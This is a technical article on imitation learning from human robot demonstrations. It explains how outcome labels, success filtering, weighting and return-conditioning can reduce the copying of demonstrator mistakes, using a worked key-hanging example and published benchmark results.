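# Filtering and return-conditioning of human demonstration logs to remove demonstrator mistakes

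## Mistakes in demonstration logs and how outcomes might expose them

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of someone performing it. Engineers use it when a skill is easier to demonstrate than to describe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. But people fumble and hesitate while recording, and a program that imitates them well will copy these mistakes too. Some remedies also record the outcome of each attempt, such as whether it succeeded or how long it took. If bad outcomes tend to follow bad actions, they can help identify which recorded actions a program should not copy.

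The practice of training controllers on logs of human demonstrations is decades old. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) logged people's actions at the controls of a flight simulator, built a decision tree from the log, and used the tree as an autopilot.

### What cloning copies

A logged human trajectory is a record of what a person saw and did, step by step, during one attempt at a task. In robotics, the person usually controls the robot arm remotely (teleoperation). Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, recorded the positions of the gripper, joints and objects, along with images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. At each time step $t$, the log pairs the situation, $s_t$, with the person's action, $a_t$. It often also includes a reward, $r_t$, a number that scores the step.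 In many robot tasks, the only reward that matters is a 1 for completing the task.

A policy is a rule, usually a trained network, that gives a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each action in each situation. The people who made the log followed a policy too, in a loose sense, although nobody wrote it down. Researchers call this mixture of habits, skills and errors the behavior policy, $\mu(a \mid s)$. Behavioral cloning (BC) trains a network to make the logged actions as probable as possible:

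$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_{\tau} \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\tau$ runs over the trajectories. The formula contains no term for how an attempt ended. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best solution is $\pi = \mu$, errors included.

*How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) lists failed grasps, missing final placements and unnecessary corrections among the errors in its demonstrations and replays. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) attributes such errors to unfamiliarity with robots and to fatigue in long sessions. Even experienced operators left erroneous attempts and hesitations in the log for *GR-RL* (2025), a ByteDance project in which a robot laces a shoe. Equipment can also cause bad entries. In the experiments of *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), the robot's hand could move in a way the operator had not commanded when hand tracking dropped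 out, and the experimenter then restarted the trial.

How much demonstrators' mistakes hurt a cloned policy depends on who recorded its training data. Mandlekar and colleagues had six operators of differing skill record 50 demonstrations each, then trained separate policies on data from the two most experienced and the two least experienced. In simulation, plain cloning put a can in the right bin in 83.3% of trials with the more experienced pair's data and 56.7% with the less experienced pair's. It fitted a square nut over a rod in 58.7% and 22.0% of trials, respectively. Not all of the gap comes from mistakes, since operators also differ in speed and strategy. Cloned policies with a memory of earlier steps nearly closed the gap on the can task (99.3% against 92.0%), but a wide gap remained on the nut task (66.0% against 39.3%).

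Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested the effect of a single kind of error. A scripted controller carried a simulated object to a goal, and Bedi altered 40% of the demonstrations so that the gripper opened on the way and dropped it. Cloning from this set succeeded in 36.0% of trials, against 62.7% for the same number of clean demonstrations. Bedi argues that hand tremor should do less damage, because random movements average out, while a wrong release at a particular stage of the task does not. However, the averaging seems to need a lot of data. With milder defects such as tremor and early cut-offs, cloning from 150 demonstrations in the contaminated set still succeeded in only 55.3% of trials, against 72.0% for clean demonstrations, though results varied widely between training runs.

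### A hundred attempts to hang a key

In an invented example, an operator steers a robot arm to hang a key on a hook and records 100 attempts. In 60 of them, the operator aligns the hole in the key with the hook before moving forward, and 90% of these attempts succeed. In the other 40, the operator pushes straight in without aligning, and 50% succeed. Pushing straight in is a mistake because the operator, if asked afterwards, would not choose to do it again.

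| What the operator did | Attempts | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned first | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Pushed straight in (mistake) | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 26 |

The success rates are invented but not far-fetched. In a task of putting a mug in a box, *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* counted 320 successes in 600 attempts by novices with the standard display, and 360 in 400 by experts. (That is a difference between people, whereas the key log has one person with two habits.)

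Let $p$ be the probability that a cloned policy aligns first. The quantity that training maximizes is $60 \log p + 40 \log (1-p)$, and it peaks where $60/p = 40/(1-p)$, at $p = 0.6$. So the clone pushes straight in 40% of the time, exactly as often as the operator did, and it succeeds with probability

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.74$$

which is the operator's own average. A real clone would probably do somewhat worse, because its small errors lead it into situations that the log does not cover.

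The 40% figure depends on the clone drawing its actions at the frequencies in the log. A clone that always took the most probable action would align every time here and succeed 90% of the time, without any outcome labels. *Transcendence* (2024) studies this effect in chess. Its networks trained on the games of players up to a certain strength, and could play better than those players when they strongly favored the likeliest moves. Favoring the likeliest moves works like a majority vote over everyone in the data. The vote removes errors that are scattered or in the minority, but if the operator had pushed straight in 60 times out of 100, a clone that followed the majority would do so every time.

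### Return, value and advantage

An outcome label is any recorded or estimated measure of how an attempt, or a part of it, turned out. The theory of learning from rewards works with a few standard quantities of this kind. The return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, and the return-to-go is the same sum from the current step on:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

Here $T$ is the last step. Some definitions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. In the key log, the return is 1 if the key ends up on the hook and 0 otherwise.

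The value of a situation is the return to expect from there if the behavior policy carries on as usual:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[ R_t \mid s_t = s \right]$$

At the start of an attempt to hang the key, that is 0.74. The advantage of an action is how much better than the value it does on average:

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[ R_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a \right] - V(s)$$

Aligning first has an advantage of $0.90 - 0.74 = +0.16$, and pushing straight in has $0.50 - 0.74 = -0.24$. These advantages clearly distinguish the good habit from the bad one, which the returns of single attempts do not. But an engineer can read a return directly off the log, while an advantage has to be estimated by averaging over many similar moments. The key log has 40 pushes from the same starting point to average over, but a long recording of a person folding laundry may never show the same situation twice.

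### Mistaken is not the same as unsuccessful

It is easy to slide from "this attempt went badly" to "the person did something wrong". The two judgments have different subjects. A demonstrator mistake is an action that the demonstrator, given their own aim, would not choose again, so whether an action was a mistake depends on what the person was trying to do. Whether a return is high or low depends on what happened and on how someone chose to score it. All four combinations occur:

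| | High return | Low return |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | A clean success: the operator aligns the key and hangs it. | A slow safety check: the operator stops to test that the hook is firm, and a score that counts seconds drops. |
| Mistaken | A careless move that happens to work: the operator pushes without looking and the key catches. | A fumble that ruins the task: the operator drops the key behind a cabinet. |

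Outcome labels alone can't identify every mistake, because good actions can precede a setback or failure, and mistakes can occur in attempts that succeed. In one *GR-RL* demonstration, the robot takes the slow but deliberate step of putting the shoelace down to grip it better. A measure that rewarded only holding the lace would count this as a setback. Good actions can also fail through bad luck, as in the six attempts in which the operator aligned the key properly and it fell off anyway. Conversely, most of the recordings in *GR-RL* end in success, yet the team still marked moments in them when the operator had to try again.

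An outcome label separates the columns of this table, but it helps distinguish the rows only to the extent that mistakes change results. In the key log they do, since 20 of the 26 failures contain the mistake, compared with 20 of the 74 successes. However, the success flag can't distinguish those 20 successes from the 54 without the mistake. For the safety check, the label is misleading because a score based on speed penalizes a deliberate action by the operator.

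People who judge decisions also confuse the quality of a decision with its result. *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), an Amstat News column by the statistician Mark Otto, draws a similar grid of good and bad decisions against good and bad results. Otto calls a bad decision with a good result "dumb luck" and thinks it does the most damage, because it is rewarded before anyone notices the flaw. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) measured the confusion in 692 people, who read about a decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Only the decision-maker and the outcome varied. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated a physician's decision at 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count showed the bias. So having a reviewer grade the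 moves in a recording probably does not help much if the reviewer has already seen how it ends.

Demonstrations can also be bad examples without containing mistakes. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) describes a person who teaches a robot to pick up a spoon by gripping the edge of its head. The person chose this grip deliberately and it worked, but the spoon may slip when the robot tries it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) makes the more general point that some demonstrations can harm a policy even when all the demonstrations in the set are successful. Neither a success flag nor a perfect account of what the demonstrator intended would identify these demonstrations.

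### Filtering, weighting and conditioning

There are three main ways to use outcome labels in training, and each makes a policy cloned from the key log more likely to align first. One is filtered behavioral cloning (filtered BC), which discards trajectories whose return falls below a cutoff and runs ordinary behavioral cloning on the rest. For example, in *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) kept the top 10% of trajectories on some tasks and every trajectory that reached the goal on a maze task.

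Weighting keeps the whole log but makes some actions count more than others in training. In advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an action's weight is $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ is the action's estimated advantage. A smaller $\beta$ favors high-advantage actions more strongly.

Return-conditioning keeps every demonstration and gives the network the return as an extra input, so that it learns which actions went with good results and which with bad ones. To run the policy, the user sets a high target return, and the network produces the actions that went with similar returns in the log.

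Weighting came before return-conditioning. Reward-weighted regression (Peters and Schaal, 2007) weights actions by the exponential of the return, and *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses the advantage instead. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed that a network take rewards as commands, of the form "get so much reward within so much time", instead of predicting them. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) independently arrived at much the same idea in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, reasoning that an action with a mediocre result is a good example of how to get a mediocre result. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) then used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which takes in a trajectory as one sequence of returns-to-go, situations and actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)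 devotes a chapter to the method.

Much of this early work used data from software agents. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained on the recorded play of a program learning Atari games and on the movements of simulated walking robots. These programs have no goal except the reward, so researchers rarely had to consider a gap between what the demonstrator intended and what the score measured.

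## Which outcome labels can reveal a mistake

Unlike an Atari game, a recording of a person at work doesn't come with a score, so whoever builds the log has to decide what to record about the outcome. Engineers commonly use six kinds of label, each of which reveals different mistakes.

| Label | Mistakes it catches | Mistakes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Success flag | Those that ruin the attempt | A pause, or a dropped object that the operator picked up again |
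| Completion time | Pauses, retries and detours | A careless shortcut that happened to work |
| Score, such as points for each part of the task | A skipped or spoiled part | Anything outside the scoring rules |
| Human quality rating | Visible clumsiness, even in a success | The moment at which it happened |
| Hand-marked mistake segments | The mistake itself, with its start and end | Errors that the annotator takes for intended moves |
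| Output of a learned progress or reward model | Visible setbacks, such as a drop | Errors that look like progress, such as a neat placement in the wrong bin |

Completion time takes no extra effort to record and tracks skill fairly well. In the data that Mandlekar and colleagues collected, the two most experienced operators needed 143 steps on average to put the can in the bin, the middle pair 181, and the least experienced pair 304. But the last pair's times varied so much (a standard deviation of 148 steps) that any cutoff on time would keep many of their recordings. Length can also make other labels look better than they are. Bedi (2026), in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, describes an earlier experiment in which five of seven quality metrics detected defective demonstrations almost perfectly, but only because they measured recording length. The best detector also produced one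 of the worst policies when Bedi used it as a filter.

Human ratings often apply to the demonstrator rather than to each recording. Mandlekar and colleagues sorted their six operators into "worse", "okay" and "better" pairs, so even a beginner's clean demonstration is labeled "worse". Even success or failure can be hard to judge from video. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), one person watched 200 clips that robot hobbyists and researchers had shared online and found 65 too ambiguous to classify.

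Marking mistakes by hand gives the most direct label, but it takes time and depends on where the annotator thinks a mistake begins. In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) marked retries and failures in recordings of bowl stacking and key hanging, then shifted the marked boundaries to check that their conclusions still held. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoided judging every frame by writing rules for what earns credit in each task. Annotators marked the moments when something was completed, lost or undone, and a program used the rules to turn these events into a score over time. In more than a third of the recordings, rules that credited every completed action gave a different final score from rules that withdrew credit when the result was undone.

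### Four conditions and how to check them

Whichever label an engineer picks, it can identify a mistake only if the log meets four conditions.

1. People took different actions in similar situations. If every operator pushes the key straight in, no label can show that aligning it first works better. To check, take a sample of moments, find the most similar moments in other recordings, and see whether the actions differ.

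2. The mistake changes the recorded outcome. To check, mark mistakes by hand in a few dozen recordings and compare the label with and without them. In the invented key log, the success rates are 50% and 90%. If the two groups come out alike, the log needs a different label.

3. Actions decide the outcome more than chance does. To check, repeat the same action from the same starting point and see how much the result varies. The key log does rather badly here, because the choice between aligning and pushing explains only a fifth of the variance in success (0.038 of 0.192). A single failure therefore says little about what the operator did. Over 100 attempts the gap of 40 percentage points is still about 4.5 times its standard error, but over ten attempts it would be only 1.4 times. More data can make up for bad luck that strikes all actions alike.

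4. The log holds what the demonstrator knew. Suppose the operator sometimes pushes straight in because they can see, from an angle that no camera covers, that the hole already lines up. These pushes succeed, and pushing blindly then looks better than it is. To check, give a cloned policy a longer history or another camera view and see whether it predicts the operator's actions better on recordings it has not trained on. If it does, the shorter record left something out. Information that nobody recorded will not turn up this way, so it is also worth asking the operators.

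Human logs often seem to fail the last condition. Mandlekar and colleagues warn that people may act on their own past actions, the history of the attempt and the feel of the control device, as well as the current situation. When they trained cloned policies on demonstrations from several people, adding a memory of earlier steps raised success on a two-arm hammer handover task from 11.3% to 65.3%. Memory may also help for other reasons, such as making the robot's movements more consistent.

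Even a log that meets all four conditions shows only which actions lower the recorded outcome, and some of those actions, like the slow safety check, are deliberate.

### When every demonstration succeeds

Robomimic, a 2021 study by Mandlekar and colleagues, became a standard test of learning from human data. Six operators recorded 300 demonstrations for each task, and every demonstration ends with the task done. The success flag is therefore always 1 and can't be used to distinguish a beginner's fumbling demonstration from an expert's.

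The study nevertheless compared cloning with offline reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to learn from a fixed log without making new attempts. Two of the methods it tested, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) and conservative Q-learning (CQL), are dynamic programming methods, which learn values from single transitions between one situation and the next. Their only reward was a 1 for completing the task, but they discount later rewards, so completion time in effect becomes the label. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, for example, a success after 143 steps is worth 0.24 at the start, and a success after 304 steps is worth only 0.05.

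It did not help much. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs, with the best checkpoint from each.

| Demonstrations | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, six operators | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 |
| Square nut, six operators | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| Can, recorded from software agents of mixed skill | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
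| Can, 100 successes and 100 staged failures | 64.0 | 70.0 | 44.7 | 6.0 |

BCQ beat cloning on the software agents' data and lost to it on the human data. The bottom row shows most clearly that even a label identifying the mistake is of little use if the learning method cannot exploit it. One experienced operator recorded two attempts from each of 100 starting positions, placing the can in the bin once and tossing it out of the robot's reach once. (The tosses were deliberate, so they only stand in for mistakes.) The label perfectly separates good from bad actions in matching situations, yet both dynamic programming methods did worse than cloning, which ignores the label. Cloning with memory comes close to 100% when it trains on 100 good demonstrations of this task, so deleting the failures would probably have beaten every method in the table.

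These results are five years old, but researchers still use the data. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), an offline reinforcement learning method, includes 900 of the six operators' demonstrations in its tests. In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) used the set with staged failures and treated the flags on its recordings as unknown. They scored each recorded action by how closely its effect on the network's training resembled that of the best-matching action in ten successful demonstrations, then averaged the scores within each recording and kept the highest-scoring recordings. Policies trained on this selection succeeded up to 23.2% more often in simulation than policies trained on the selections of rival methods. A few known good examples can therefore replace a label on every recording, at least when the failures are as obvious as a thrown can.

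### Critical states

Why would a method that uses rewards lose to one that ignores them? Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, worked out when it should win instead. Their central idea is the critical state, a situation in which only a few actions are good enough. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. A state is non-critical if a large set of actions satisfies

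$$\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a') - Q^*(s,a) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{H}$$

where $H$ is roughly the number of steps in the task and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance, and the remaining actions are worse by a clear margin. A robot hand can approach a cup along many paths, but once it closes its fingers there are few ways to get it right.

The analysis assumes that the total reward of an attempt is bounded, as with a single reward for success. If an attempt contains about one critical state on average, and the log samples every action in every situation often enough, a suitable offline method that learns values does at least as well as cloning, even on near-expert demonstrations. In the non-critical states, the offline method only has to avoid the clearly bad actions, which it can do quickly, while cloning has to reproduce the demonstrator's exact mix of actions everywhere. In the critical states, the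 two do equally well. If the demonstrator is perfect at every step and the robot starts from the same situations as the demonstrator, neither method does better than the other.

The same idea helps predict which mistakes a success flag will reveal. Lining up the key is a critical moment, so an error there makes some attempts fail, and the flag records those failures. A wobble on the way to the hook usually affects only the completion time, so it may not be worth removing if the engineer cares only about success.

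Kumar and colleagues also showed that noisy data can be an advantage. When a log covers the situations and actions that the best policy would need, the bound on an offline method's shortfall grows with $\sqrt{H}$, compared with $H$ for cloning from an expert. Noisy data also had the advantage in their experiments with scripted robot controllers, where CQL trained on noisy logs succeeded in 85.7% to 92.4% of trials on three tasks, while cloning from equally many expert demonstrations succeeded in 14.5% to 33.2%. The evidence from human recordings is much weaker. On simulated tasks for a robot hand, CQL did better than cloning at hammering (78.1% against 71.0%), worse at opening a door (79.1% against 86.3%) and about the same at turning a pen, while both failed completely at moving an object. Those figures come after careful tuning, and untuned CQL did worse than cloning on all three tasks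 that either method could do.

More recent work suggests that the label caused some of the trouble. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to estimate progress at each frame of a video, and used its output as the reward for offline reinforcement learning on a mixture of expert and noisy demonstrations. On two tasks with a low-cost robot arm, the resulting policies succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative reward. The alternatives included a plain reward for success. The exact ratio is uncertain because each policy had only 20 trials, but the direction makes sense, since a reward that arrives soon after an action is less affected by the rest of the attempt.

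### What wrong labels cost

So far the labels have been correct. Suppose instead that a log holds 100 attempts with no success flag, of which 60 really succeeded and 40 failed, and that an automatic labeler passes 95% of the successes and 20% of the failures. It keeps

$$60 \times 0.95 + 40 \times 0.20 = 57 + 8 = 65$$

episodes. Eight of the 65, or 12%, are failures, down from 40% in the full log, at a price of three lost successes.

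The share of failures among the kept episodes depends heavily on the log's success rate. If only 20 attempts had succeeded and 80 had failed, the same labeler would keep 19 successes and 16 failures, so nearly half of the kept episodes would be failures. The kind of labeling error also matters. In the original log, passing every success would barely change the share of failures, but passing only 10% of the failures would almost halve it, to 7%. When successes are plentiful, a strict labeler is usually the better choice.

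The failures labeled as successes are probably not a random sample of all failures. A labeler is more likely to pass an episode in which the key almost caught on the hook than one in which it fell on the floor, and if the same near miss recurs, the cloned policy will learn it. An engineer can estimate both pass rates by checking some episodes by hand, but needs a fair number of failures. With 40 failures, an estimate of 20% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

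### How accurate reward models are in 2026

Most automatic labelers are now built on vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Researchers often report a labeler's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. The imaginary labeler above has a balanced accuracy of 87.5%, which is optimistic for an unfamiliar log. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, and the best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached 77%. If a model of that quality accepted 77% of successes and 23% of failures, 17% of the episodes it kept from the log above would be failures. If it were biased toward success and accepted 90% of successes and 36% of failures, the share would be 21%. *FailBench* found such a bias when the evidence was ambiguous.

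Two of the sources contain ordinary recordings of people operating robots, and both were among the hardest. The best model reached 71% on one and 60% on the other, which consists of fiddly assembly work; guessing gives 50%. Models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, and badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully seated. Contact may take up only a few dozen pixels. Cropping the video to the relevant area raised the best model's average by 2.3 points.

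Training on a particular robot helps, but the gain may not carry over to other settings. Chen's RoboJev had a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new recordings of a type of arm it was trained on, and 78.2% on recordings from laboratories and set-ups that were not in its training data. The model Chen started from scored 79.4% on the latter, so the extra training did not improve accuracy there.

Judging single moments is harder than judging whole attempts. Robometer, a model that estimates progress at each frame, is trained on over a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot. In a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, the target for frame $t$ is a progress of $t/T$. Failed attempts have no such target, so the model instead learns to choose the better of two videos, such as a success over a failure, or a normal recording over one that partly runs backwards. The target $t/T$ keeps rising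 while the operator hesitates, so these labels don't teach the model to give a lower score to a pause in a successful demonstration.

Robometer orders whole attempts better than the other models tested. When it ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, its rank correlation with the true order was 0.64, against 0.50 for the next best model (1 is a perfect order and 0 is chance). Its average F1 for detecting failures, 0.81, is harder to interpret because 70 of the 100 test recordings were failures. F1 combines the share of failures a model finds with the share of its failure labels that are correct. If failures count as the positive class, a model that labeled every recording a failure would score about 0.82.

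The broadest comparison, by Liang, Lin and colleagues, covers 27 models, including Robometer, on 1,117 videos of robots running learned policies. The best models are good enough to filter whole recordings. The tenth of attempts with the highest final scores from Robometer or OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol contained about twice the usual share of fully completed attempts. No model tracked setbacks reliably. When shown the frames of a whole video in order, GPT-6.1 Sol detected 24% of the moments when the task moved backwards, and 74% of the setbacks it reported were real. Robometer detected 26%, but only 18% of the setbacks it reported were real. Models detected drops more readily than wrong placements, and none could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment.

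A popular test does not reveal this weakness. It measures whether a model's progress estimates rise over the course of successful videos. Robometer scores 0.94 out of 1 on unfamiliar ones, but a model that tracked only elapsed time would score 1. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), another survey, likewise concludes that successful demonstrations alone cannot distinguish a measure of progress from a measure of elapsed time.

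*FLORA* (2026) reports a model that catches 53.3% of the steps where something goes wrong, while no other model in the comparison catches more than 11.7%. But it also flags about 11% of normal steps. If only 5% of the steps in a log were failures, about four in five flagged steps would be normal, and deleting every flagged step would remove far more good data than bad.

Models trained for one task can label single moments more accurately. Wang and colleagues trained such a model on pairs of frames from the same recording to detect whether the task had moved forward between them, then compared its labels with hand-marked ones on new recordings. On the key-hanging task, the model labeled as good 89.1% of the frames that annotators had marked as good, and the annotators agreed with 90.7% of its good labels.

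## Keeping only the best trajectories

Reward models score whole recordings more accurately than single moments, so methods that keep or discard whole recordings are a sensible place to start. The simplest is filtered BC, which some papers call top-% BC. It needs no estimate of value or advantage and works with any policy network.

### The procedure

1. Compute a return for each recording, such as a success flag, a score, or the completion time with a minus sign.
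2. Put the recordings into groups that share a task and a similar starting situation.
3. Sort each group by return and choose a cut, such as the top half. With a success flag, the cut is success itself.
4. Clone the recordings that pass.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a few other cuts, try each policy on the task, and keep the best.

It is easy to forget to group recordings by starting position before ranking them. Suppose the score is completion time, and the key starts next to the hook in half of the recordings and at the far end of the table in the other half. If all the recordings are ranked together, a clumsy attempt from nearby ranks above a clean one from far away. The policy would then learn some clumsy movements and get few examples of the long reach.

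When Chen and colleagues introduced Decision Transformer, they compared policies trained on the best 10%, 25%, 40% and 100% of trajectories. They noted that the only way to find the best fraction is to run the trained policies, so they did not consider filtered BC a realistic method. This objection doesn't rule the method out for an engineer with a robot, who will test the policy anyway, but the tests are noisy. With 25 trials per policy and success rates near 80%, the difference between two measured success rates has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the best-looking of four fractions may well have come out ahead by luck.

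### How filtering changes the frequency of a mistake

Suppose the engineer keeps only the successes. Bayes' rule then gives the frequency of action $a$ in situation $s$ among the recordings that remain:

$$\mu(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \mu(a \mid s) \, \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

The filter multiplies each action's frequency by the action's own success rate divided by the average success rate. With a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the denominator is the value $V(s)$, so actions with a positive advantage become more common and actions with a negative advantage become rarer. An action disappears only if it always fails. (In a task with many steps, the formula holds at each step as long as $s$ contains everything that affects both the action and the outcome.)

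In the invented key log, the operator pushes straight in 40% of the time and succeeds in half of those attempts. After filtering, the frequency of the mistake is

$$0.40 \times \frac{0.50}{0.74} = 0.27$$

and a policy cloned from the 74 successes succeeds with probability

$$0.73 \times 0.9 + 0.27 \times 0.5 = 0.79$$

Filtering lowers the mistake rate from 40% to 27% and raises the success rate from 74% to 79%. For a single decision like this one, the gain in success rate equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the average success rate, here $0.038 / 0.74 = 0.05$. Filtering therefore helps little when good and bad actions succeed about equally often.

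A stricter cut would not help. The 20 lucky pushes have the same return as the 54 proper alignments, so keeping only the top 10% would delete successes at random. Filtering the same log again would change nothing, because every remaining recording is a success. If the robot made new attempts with the cloned policy and the engineer filtered those, pushing straight in would fall further, to 17%.

Filtering can also help a policy that always takes its most probable action. If the operator had pushed straight in 60 times out of 100, filtering would leave 36 successful alignments and 30 successful pushes. Aligning would then be the more common choice, so the policy would align every time instead of never.

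### Long tasks

The key log has one decision per attempt. Suppose instead that a task has ten decisions, that the operator gets each one wrong 10% of the time, and that each error ruins the attempt 30% of the time. The attempt survives each decision with probability $1 - 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.97$, so

$$P(\text{success}) = 0.97^{10} = 0.74$$

The chance of ten correct decisions is only $0.9^{10} = 0.35$. Among the successes, the share with at least one error is therefore

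$$1 - \frac{0.35}{0.74} = 0.53$$

More than half of the recordings that pass the filter still contain a mistake. By Bayes' rule, the error rate per decision in those recordings is $0.1 \times 0.70 / 0.97 = 0.072$, so deleting a quarter of the log reduces it only from 10% to 7.2%. A policy cloned from the remaining recordings would succeed about 80% of the time.

| Decisions per attempt | Attempts that succeed | Successes that contain an error | Error rate per decision after filtering |
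|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 74% | 53% | 7.2% |
| 50 | 22% | 98% | 7.2% |

With fifty decisions, the engineer throws away 78% of the log and gets the same modest reduction in errors. The share of errors the filter removes depends on how often an error ruins the attempt, and ranges from none if errors never do to all if they always do.

A more detailed label catches more errors. If a harmless error usually adds a few seconds, ranking the successful recordings by completion time will put many of the flawed ones at the bottom. But in the ten-decision task, filtering with a label that revealed every error would keep only 35 of 100 recordings, and each of the 65 discarded would probably contain mostly good decisions.

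### Benchmark scores

Most of the published scores for filtered BC come from D4RL, a public collection of logs for offline reinforcement learning, in which an expert policy scores 100. Chen and colleagues tested it on eight logs of programs controlling simulated robots, six from D4RL and two similar ones they made themselves. The average score was 39.5 for cloning everything, 49.4 for the top 40%, 52.7 for the top 25% and 56.7 for the top 10%, compared with 56.1 for Decision Transformer. The gains came mostly from logs that covered a program's training from the beginning, when it still performed badly. On one of those, for a hopping robot, the top 10% scored 70.6 and the whole log 27.6. Filtering made little difference when the whole log came from a single half-trained program.

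On small logs of Atari games, the same cut did much worse than cloning everything. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, cloning the top 10% scored 28.5 on Breakout and 2.5 on Pong, while cloning everything scored 138.9 and 85.2. Each log held 500,000 steps, and a tenth of that was apparently too little to learn a game from screen images.

Emmons and colleagues ran filtered BC on a wider range of D4RL logs. In the kitchen task, a simulated robot arm does several chores in a row, such as opening a microwave and flipping a switch.

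| Log | Cloning | Filtered BC |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robots (average of 12 logs) | 39.6 | 56.2 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (average of 6) | 16.7 | 41.4 |
| Kitchen, all recordings complete the sequence | 65.0 | 4.0 |
| Kitchen, some recordings complete it | 38.0 | 66.0 |
| Kitchen, no recording completes it | 51.5 | 40.0 |

Only the kitchen logs come from people, and filtering them lowered the average score from 51.5 to 36.7. The three rows differ in how many recordings complete the sequence. When only some do, the return separates useful examples from less useful ones. When all do, there is probably little to remove, and keeping a tenth of an already small set ruins the policy. When none do, the policy has to combine pieces from different recordings (stitching), and filtering deletes pieces it needs.

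Filtered BC still does well against more complicated methods. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) moved all rewards in nine D4RL logs to the end of each recording. Filtered BC with a 10% cut beat Decision Transformer on seven of them, averaged 78.2 against 75.4, and trained in about a third of the time. On two robot-arm tasks with a success flag, cloning only the successes raised the success rate from 46% to 94% for lifting a cube and from 45% to 84% for placing a can. Omori and colleagues explain that a return that arrives only at the end does little more than mark which recordings are good, so conditioning on it should produce roughly the same policy as filtering by it.

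However, the arm recordings came from software agents at different stages of training. The team left out the benchmark's human recordings because earlier work had found that plain cloning already did well on them. Agents early in training fail constantly and in obvious ways, whereas the human operators completed every attempt, so these gains are probably an upper limit on how much a success filter would improve results on human data.

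### What the cut throws away

The largest test on human data comes from the strategy game StarCraft II. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained policies on recorded online games, where players have skill ratings from 0 to about 7000. They started with players rated above 3500, the top 22%, and tried stricter filters. Each game counts as two episodes, one from each player's side. The table shows how often the cloned policy beat a strong built-in computer opponent.

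| Training data | Episodes | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings above 3500, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Ratings above 6000, wins and losses | 64,894 | 65% |
| Ratings above 6000, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
| First row, then fine-tuning on wins above 6200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

Training only on wins by highly rated players produced a worse policy, and Mathieu and colleagues attribute this to the loss of data. Their explanation seems right, because in a separate test, training on a tenth of the episodes worked almost as well as training on the full set, but much smaller sets did clearly worse. The rating cutoff of 6000 keeps only 2.3% of the episodes. Keeping only wins then halves the remaining data without improving it much, since the matchmaking system pairs players of similar skill and losers at that level also make many good moves.

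Two details limit the comparison. The team trained only one policy per row because training was expensive. Every policy also received the player's rating as an input, which the team set to the maximum when the policy played. The policy in the first row was therefore already imitating the best players to some extent, even though it had learned from everyone.

Judging by the last row, one way around the problem is to train the policy on all the game data and then briefly, with smaller updates, on the best of it. The same method should suit robots, because even a beginner's recording shows what a gripper looks like when it closes on a cup. Another option is to keep every recording and give the policy a label for whether each one is good.

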